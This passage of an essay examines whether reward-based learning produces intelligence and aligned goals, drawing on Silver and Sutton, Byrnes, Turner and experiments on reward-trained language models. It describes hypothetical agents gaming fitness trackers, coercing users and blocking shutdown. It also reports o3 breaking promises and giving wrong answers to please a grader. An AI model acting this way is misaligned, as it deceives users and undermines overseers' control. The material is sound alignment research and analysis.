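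Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton accepted that this wasn't a bad idea in principle, but he objected that researchers who build in human knowledge tend to get attached to it, and that methods relying on learning and computing power have always overtaken theirs. AlphaProof fits this pattern poorly, since it began with 100,000 human proofs. Patel added that people start with imitation too. Nobody living in the Arctic could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such imitation a thin layer on top of the trial and error that people share with squirrels.

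Sutton's argument about learning on the job was stronger. A new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its clients like. Nobody could put all of that into a training set, because the world is too big and too varied. Patel pointed out that a model can change its approach partway through a problem when it detects a mistake. But Sutton wants the network itself to change, so that the agent keeps what it learned. This is an objection to how language models learn, but it doesn't show that they lack the core of intelligence, because an agent could have goals and still be bad at learning on the job.

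### Two new laboratories

Both men have since left their employers to pursue the idea. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). It was the largest first round of venture funding ever raised in Europe. By September Silver had recruited six people as cofounders, including three who had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

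In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, the company's investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin say it aims to build a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. This goes further than the 2025 paper, which praised AlphaProof even though that system used human proofs. Silver told WIRED in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026) that he plans to place agents in simulations where they can learn to achieve goals and work together, but he gave few details of what the simulations would contain.

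Sutton left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's company, in July 2026 to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His cofounder is his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they aim to build a mind that never stops learning, has a trillion adjustable numbers and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem Sutton calls "totally curable".

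Sutton and Javed also argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, Silver's agents may master their simulations and still have much to learn outside them. Silver could answer that trial and error in the real world is slow and sometimes dangerous, and that even a simplified world may teach skills that carry over. The two companies' announcements cover aims, money and staff, so they are evidence of how seriously investors take the idea, not of whether it works. The idea has also not won over the rest of the field. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can achieve a great deal.

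### The tracker on the paint shaker

Silver and Sutton think their two-level scheme would make agents safer as well as more useful. If a machine told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set one another targets and revise them when someone games the system. They add that the scheme wouldn't guarantee perfect results.

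Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mostly by reinforcement. But he argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that their scheme would not make such an AI care about anyone. If an agent gets points for the steps on its user's tracker, it can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it gets points for sleep, it can drug the user. If it is powerful enough, it can force her to exercise for the rest of her life and stop her from switching it off. An agent asked to help someone with Spanish could bribe or threaten the examiner.

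Maya's feedback is supposed to prevent this, but an agent can influence her feedback. If the agent's real reward is Maya's satisfaction, it can score highly by frightening her into saying she is satisfied. If instead it tries to maximise only the reward as the network calculates it now, and her complaints change the network, it has the reason Bostrom described for protecting its goal. By its original scoring, the evening runs are worth 19 points a day and the walks 15. A complaint that leads it to recommend the walks would lower its score by four points a day, so it would do better to keep Maya from noticing how tired she is.

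Byrnes imagines the network choosing among a hundred kinds of measurement and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every reward it could choose would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them does not help. He gives examples and challenges his opponents to write down a reward that he can't find a way to exploit, but this is not a proof. A network that understood language might recognise that a paint shaker isn't a person walking. Byrnes replies that putting a second learning system inside the reward changes how the agent cheats but doesn't stop it, and the agent would presumably search for whatever fooled that system.

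He accepts that the scheme would work for a while. Engineers already train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to go on producing impressive and profitable systems. It fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Silver and Sutton's answer seems adequate for a coach that can only send messages to Maya's phone, but it is much less convincing for the superhuman agents they predict in the same paper.

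Byrnes also thinks that learning from people has an advantage that Silver and Sutton overlook. Someone who sees a man queuing for ice cream learns what he wants and how to get it, but this gives her a reason to queue only if she wants ice cream too. Most people have further reasons to act on what they learn about others, because they have inborn drives to fit in and to care about other people. Language models lack these drives, but they pick up much ordinary decency by imitating people who have them. An agent that learned only from its own experience would have neither the drives nor the people to imitate. It could predict people's feelings perfectly and still be indifferent to them, unless its reward made it care. Byrnes believes that such a reward probably exists, since something in the human brain seems to make people care about others, but he says that nobody yet knows how to write it.

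### When the means earn reward

An agent could learn the wrong goal from a user's honest answers, even if it never deceived or coerced her. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, start with a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true will serve her more vegetables even when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

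In their model, a small confusion of this kind can do a lot of harm. The model has three states, which we can call waiting, the means and the end. An agent usually needs many attempts to get from waiting to the means. From there it can stay or move on to the end, after which it returns to waiting. The person gets nothing for waiting, loses 1 for each step at the means, and gains a large reward at the end.

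Suppose the large reward is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A full round then takes 100 steps and brings 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.99 a step, which is the best possible average. The worst is a loss of 1 a step, from staying at the means.

Now suppose the agent learns a reward $\hat{r}$ that mixes the person's true reward $r$ with the value $V$ of each state, meaning how much better off she expects to be in the long run for having got there:

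$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V$$

The means has a high value because it leads straight to the end. Compared with waiting, the means is worth about 97 and the end about 99. Let $\beta$ (beta) be 0.03, so that the learned reward is 97 per cent correct.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97 | about 1.9 |
| End | 100 | 99 | about 100 |

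A full round now earns the agent about 102 over 100 steps, or 1.02 per step, while staying at the means earns 1.9 per step. The agent will therefore stay there forever, which is the worst possible result for the person. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, if the end is rewarding enough and the wait is long enough.

Reward and value are also easy to mix up. Engineers often learn a reward by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. People tend to prefer the clip that seems more likely to lead to a good outcome, but the usual method assumes they are judging only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value in place of the reward. In an earlier experiment they discuss, an agent learned from human judgements to play the video game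 *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Rewarding an agent for a means to a goal can help. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird did better with a reward for novelty, which it couldn't earn by repeating itself. Such rewards are dangerous when an agent can earn the reward for the means repeatedly but the reward for the end only rarely.

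A health agent could easily be in that position. Suppose Maya wants to run one marathon, and in her weekly reports she says she is happiest when her training is going well. Because the race happens only once and good training weeks can go on indefinitely, an agent that has learned to reward such weeks might keep finding reasons to postpone the race.

Silver and Sutton's emphasis on consequences would help a little. Someone who says how a cake tasted is forecasting less than someone who chooses between recipes. But Maya's pleasure in a good week is partly a forecast about the marathon, even though she is reporting on the past. She could complain after a year without a race, and the network would adjust. Marklund and colleagues expect that the agent might settle on some other means after each such repair, and they would prefer a method that separates means from ends from the start.

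### A satisfied user with a bad goal

Suppose the scheme works perfectly, so that the agent never cheats and learns exactly what its user wants as an end in itself. A rich man asks for pebbles and is happier with every lorryload. His feedback will teach the network to tell pebbles from gravel and to prefer the round ones, but nothing in the process will indicate that he has enough. A woman with an eating disorder asks for help losing weight and is pleased with every kilogram she loses. Her satisfaction rewards the network for continuing, although her goal may kill her.

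Feedback can also steer an agent away from a good goal. A man recovering from a knee operation may hate his exercises and say so every day. If the network scores the exercises by his complaints, it will reward the agent for letting him rest, and he may never walk properly again.

The feedback therefore measures how the user feels about the results. This partly resembles the reflection test, because people sometimes get what they asked for and discover that they didn't want it. Maya, for example, might give up the marathon after three months of training. But a weekly rating doesn't require the full information and careful thought that the reflection test does. The feedback also doesn't provide a content test, unless the user applies one herself.

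In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests a broader standard: a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being and which responds to people's signs of happiness and distress. This standard would take account of the neighbours who have to live with the pebble quarry, and it might protect the woman with the eating disorder if the system could judge her well-being by more than her own reports. But well-being is a standard for judging goals, and somebody has to define it before a network can learn to measure it. The people in Loosemore's jars would show many signs of happiness, so those signs are not enough to define well-being.

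Sutton seems less willing to supply such a standard. He told Patel that "the reward function is arbitrary", giving the examples of winning at chess and gathering nuts, though he thinks an agent should also get some reward for understanding its surroundings better. When Patel said people should give AI good values, as they do their children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents manage to teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without having settled what morality is. An agent taught that way could refuse to help the woman lose more weight even if she kept giving it top marks.

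## What reward-trained models show about ability and goals, 2025–2026

By 2025 several companies were training language models on a large scale by rewarding correct answers. Researchers could therefore test on real systems whether reward produces ability, and whether a system trained by reward adopts reward as its goal.

### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, documents an early case in detail. A model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at mathematics and coding through training with rewards, without being shown worked solutions. It started as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. For each question, it wrote 16 answers, including its reasoning. A program gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. Neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

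The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose 2 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 each, leaving aside the reward for format. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.33. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which fits Roitblat's remark that reward only selects among behaviours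 already available.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school pupils, the model's success rate rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When it answered each question repeatedly and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor. Its answers also became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. In one transcript it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts again. Nobody had rewarded length or checking, so this is a fairly good example of what Silver and colleagues predicted, an ability that arises because it helps to earn a reward given for something else.

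Other factors besides the reward contributed to the model's performance. Its accuracy and the length of its answers both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training. The model also mixed English with Chinese and was poor at writing and general questions, so DeepSeek added other kinds of training for the version intended for users. Most importantly, the base model had already been trained on a huge amount of text, which presumably included many worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning to this earlier training followed by reinforcement learning, and adds that the questions came from unknown sources.

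### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated whether reward had taught such models to solve new kinds of problem or had made them more reliable at problems they could already solve. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training R1-Zero had. In coding and visual reasoning, some of the starting models had already had other training. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

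An invented case with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average share solved in one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average share solved in 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Training makes this model almost three times as successful on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

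In every family of models that Yue and colleagues tested, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models were also already fairly likely to produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems it could solve.

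A model with hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on very hard problems. In one set of school mathematics questions, each model had 25 that it rarely got right. The base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is much less of a worry in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

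The goal-achievement definition measures average success, so by that definition the trained models are more intelligent on these tests. Average success matters because a pupil who gets a sum right once in 128 attempts, and can't tell which attempt it was, can't do the sum. The findings count more against the view that reward produced the abilities, since much of what the models could do came from predicting human text. But the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires a rich environment, and these models were trained on a limited set of questions with checkable answers. Yue and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the methods then in use, and suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do more.

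*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) explains mathematically how training can narrow the range of methods a model uses. Suppose a model uses brute calculation in half its attempts at geometry problems, succeeding 80 per cent of the time, and a specialised theorem in the other half, succeeding 40 per cent of the time. The theorem's success rate is below the model's 60 per cent average, so training discourages it, even though it often works and may be the only way to solve a later problem.

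*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward training can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum, in which each stage prepares the model for the next. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. But practice on easier, related problems might raise its chance of success from almost zero to 1 in 100, and ordinary reward training could then raise it further.

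Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied tasks that require behaviour nobody can draw out of the base model. The models' written reasoning drifted into odd, seemingly nonsensical language on these tasks, but not on more familiar ones. Reward can evidently push a model away from the human text it first learned from, although strange wording is not itself a new ability.

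New abilities are also harder to distinguish from more reliable ones when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps and a base model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right, regardless of how the earlier steps went. It would produce the whole proof about once in a million billion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 98 per cent, it will produce the proof in more than a third of its attempts. The base model could already do each step, but nobody could have got the whole proof from it in practice. On the problems Yue and colleagues used, base models could catch up with trained ones within a feasible number of attempts, but longer problems might give a different result.

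### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had sought for decades. This is strong evidence that a system which begins by imitating people can go beyond what people have done. It is much weaker evidence about the role of reward, because these systems had also learned from human text, which contains centuries of mathematics. Such a system may take its techniques from that text, learn from reward to combine them reliably, and need a great deal of computing power to search for the right combination. The proofs don't show how much each of these contributed.

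AlphaZero shows the effect of reward more clearly because it learned without human games, but Go is far narrower than mathematics. Researchers could measure the effect of reward in mathematics by training only one of two copies of a base model with reward, then giving both the same time, tools and open problems. The test would also need a third system that learns from reward without any human text.

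Patel (2026) published a conversation among three AI researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge roughly estimated that an intermediate stage of training on artificially generated reasoning takes models about 80 per cent of the way to the level they reach after reinforcement learning. Other reward-trained models may have written some of that reasoning, so even a precise figure would not show how much of the models' ability depends on reward training.

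Another of the three, Charlie O'Neill, said that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5 per cent to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models trained this way keep reusing the same themes and character names in their stories, a drawback similar to the one Yue and colleagues found.

### Whether a reward-trained agent wants reward

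In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that training a neural network to get reward does not automatically make reward its final goal. AIXI, by contrast, has that goal by definition. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer that designers reward for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza.

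Turner's argument starts from what reward does in training. The training program uses the reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action, which Turner compares to chiselling. The network does not receive the reward as something to observe and want. If a model got a sum right because it checked its working, training strengthens the checking. It would strengthen a desire for reward only if the model already had that desire and it had helped produce the answer. A system may instead come to pursue something else that accompanied reward, such as pizza. In one well-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

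In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards, without using a model of the world to plan. The method used to train R1-Zero is one of these. A program that looks ahead for the actions with the highest predicted reward is harder to describe without saying that it aims at reward. Turner's view is also compatible with cheating. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test may not have reward itself as its goal.

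The argument is a good explanation of why reward need not become a model's goal, but it doesn't rule out that reward sometimes does, since training with reward can produce many different goals. A model trained on text about how companies train AI will have the concept of a grader, the program or model that scores its answers, and reasoning about the grader may well help it get higher scores.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

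A model whose goal is a high score and one whose goal is to do what its users intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users intend. The pebble collector posed the same problem, since nobody could tell whether its goal was pebbles or a higher count until its counter jammed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to create a similar conflict in a model's beliefs. Their longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives more detail.

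Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and scripts. One copy's documents said that graders reward one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents said the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and counted how often each used the first style. If the copy trained on documents saying that graders reward this style uses it 80 per cent of the time and the other copy uses it 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points.

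The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was the right answer. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, because a model might otherwise copy the behaviour. An earlier version of the test, which described one party's wishes at a time, failed. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style.

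To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the model meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that model's training was at fault, which is plausible but makes the check less convincing.

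They then tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at four stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users, the leadership or European law. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

In another experiment, a supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, which the model then needed to finish its task. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether the model should be honest or finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

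| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

At the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on which behaviour it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, gave a similar result.

These results may not generalise far, because they come from unfinished versions of one model, without the safety training that normally comes before release, and most of the tasks involved code. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and uneven on the other two. Even at the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break fewer promises than before, probably because they mentioned honesty so often.

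In December 2026, a course participant writing as vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reward training. This replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), also had a negative result. It is one small project on one model, but it is evidence that this kind of training does not always have the effect.

The findings are evidence against the assumption that reward automatically becomes the goal of a reward-trained agent. If it did, the early version of o3 and Olmo should both have been much more inclined to serve the grader. The findings also count against a confident reading of Turner, because o3 moved a long way towards serving its grader, but they don't quite refute him. Turner's definition requires a model to choose reward over the task, and the late version of o3 did not have to make that choice, because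 it still finished its task when it broke its promise.

One transcript comes closer to showing a model seeking reward without doing the task. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked the example to illustrate the behaviour, so it doesn't establish how often a model would do this. Their measure also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval as a final goal or as a means to something else.

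### Why some habits spread

Turner's picture suggests that training can only strengthen what a model already does, and several researchers have tried to turn this into numbers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predicting how a model's behaviour will change from two things measured before reinforcement learning. In simplified notation, a habit that appears in a share $p$ of answers and has an average advantage $\bar{A}$ gains strength, on a logarithmic scale, by

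$$\Delta\theta = c\,p\,\bar{A}$$

at each round, where $c$ depends on the training method. A habit found in 40 per cent of answers with an average advantage of 0.1 gains $0.04c$. A habit found in 1 per cent of answers gains only $0.01c$ even if its advantage is 1, so at first it falls further behind. In a toy model, the research group Geodesic similarly found that habits which start out common tend to get further ahead.

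Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the pressures in training that make a trait, meaning any recurring feature of a model's behaviour, more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues want to replace verbal arguments about why bad traits spread with testable quantities, and they checked the framework on several training set-ups.

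It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, used a toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training could make thoughts about reward dominate even if they were very rare at first.

Training on varied tasks favours general habits over skills specific to one task. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If they all use one game, a skill specific to that game can benefit from every round. If they are spread evenly over 100 games, each such skill gets only 10 rounds, while the habit of working out what will score well can still benefit from all 1,000. This may help to explain why the grader mattered more as o3's training continued. But seeking reward is only one of these general habits. Careful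 checking and doing what the user asked also help in many environments.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a motive spreads when it causes behaviour that training selects. Suppose one model answers honestly because it values honesty and another because it expects honesty to score well. As long as their answers are equally good, training favours neither, and whichever motive was more likely at the start will probably remain more likely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that the usual reasons for expecting models to seek reward also support related motives. For example, a model might care less about its score than about whatever causes training to preserve the model.

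Rewarding models for shortcuts can evidently make them more responsive to graders in general, though by very different amounts. Redwood Research had trained two open models to exploit faults in their tests, and Højmark and colleagues compared them with the original versions. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

### Coherent preferences and objectionable ones

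We can know whether a model follows its grader without knowing whether its goals are sane. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues look for a model's goals in its choices between possible outcomes. If a single set of numbers can represent those choices, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, the model behaves as if it had a utility function.

Mazeika and colleagues applied a version of the coherence test to models. A model with a consistent ranking of three outcomes would never produce circular preferences, while one that chose at random between each pair would do so a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. They found that larger and more capable models had more consistent preferences. Some of those preferences were objectionable, such as valuing an AI above some people.

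A common criticism is that such preferences shift with the wording of the question. Suppose a model must choose between saving ten people in one country and ten in another, and picks the first country 70 times in 100. If it could also answer that the two are equally good, it might always do so. Its original choices would then reflect the lack of a third answer more than how it values lives.

This criticism makes it risky to infer a stable goal from one kind of question, but it doesn't show that the models have no preferences, since people are inconsistent in the same way. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred saving 200 of 600 lives for certain to a gamble when the question described the options in terms of lives saved, but most preferred the gamble when it described the same options in terms of deaths. A model may likewise be consistent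 within each wording and contradict itself between them. To count that as incoherence, someone must first decide that the two wordings describe the same options, which is the difficulty Broome raised about what people may treat as different.

A model's behaviour would be better evidence of its goals than its statements about them. If a model's answers include the statement that it values people equally, an engineer could test whether it also treats them equally when it allocates medicine or sorts job applications, and whether rewording the task changes the result. If the same preference appeared throughout, it would be much more reasonable to call it one of the model's goals.

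Coherence still wouldn't make the goal sane, just as it doesn't make the pebble collector's goal sane. The late version of o3 also looks fairly coherent in the promise experiment, because doing what the grader rewards explains both its 87 per cent and its 9 per cent results. People who object to its conduct do so for reasons other than inconsistency.

None of these experiments applied the reflection test, which requires giving a model accurate information, letting it consider the arguments against its goal, and seeing whether it still acts on the goal afterwards. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs and observed what it did next, but the beliefs they gave it were false. Asking the model whether it still endorses its goal would not be enough, because a model pursuing a good score may endorse whichever goal it predicts the examiner will prefer.

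People still have to supply the standard for the content test. Mazeika and colleagues' measurements can show that a model values an AI above a person, but not that this is wrong. According to 张's summary of the conversation Patel hosted, Schulman expected deciding what we want to be the last task left to people, even if AI took over all the technical work. He said companies need so many people for the later stages of training because somebody has to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. A model can be rewarded for satisfying those judgements and may learn to do so very well, but a high score does not show whether the judgements were good.
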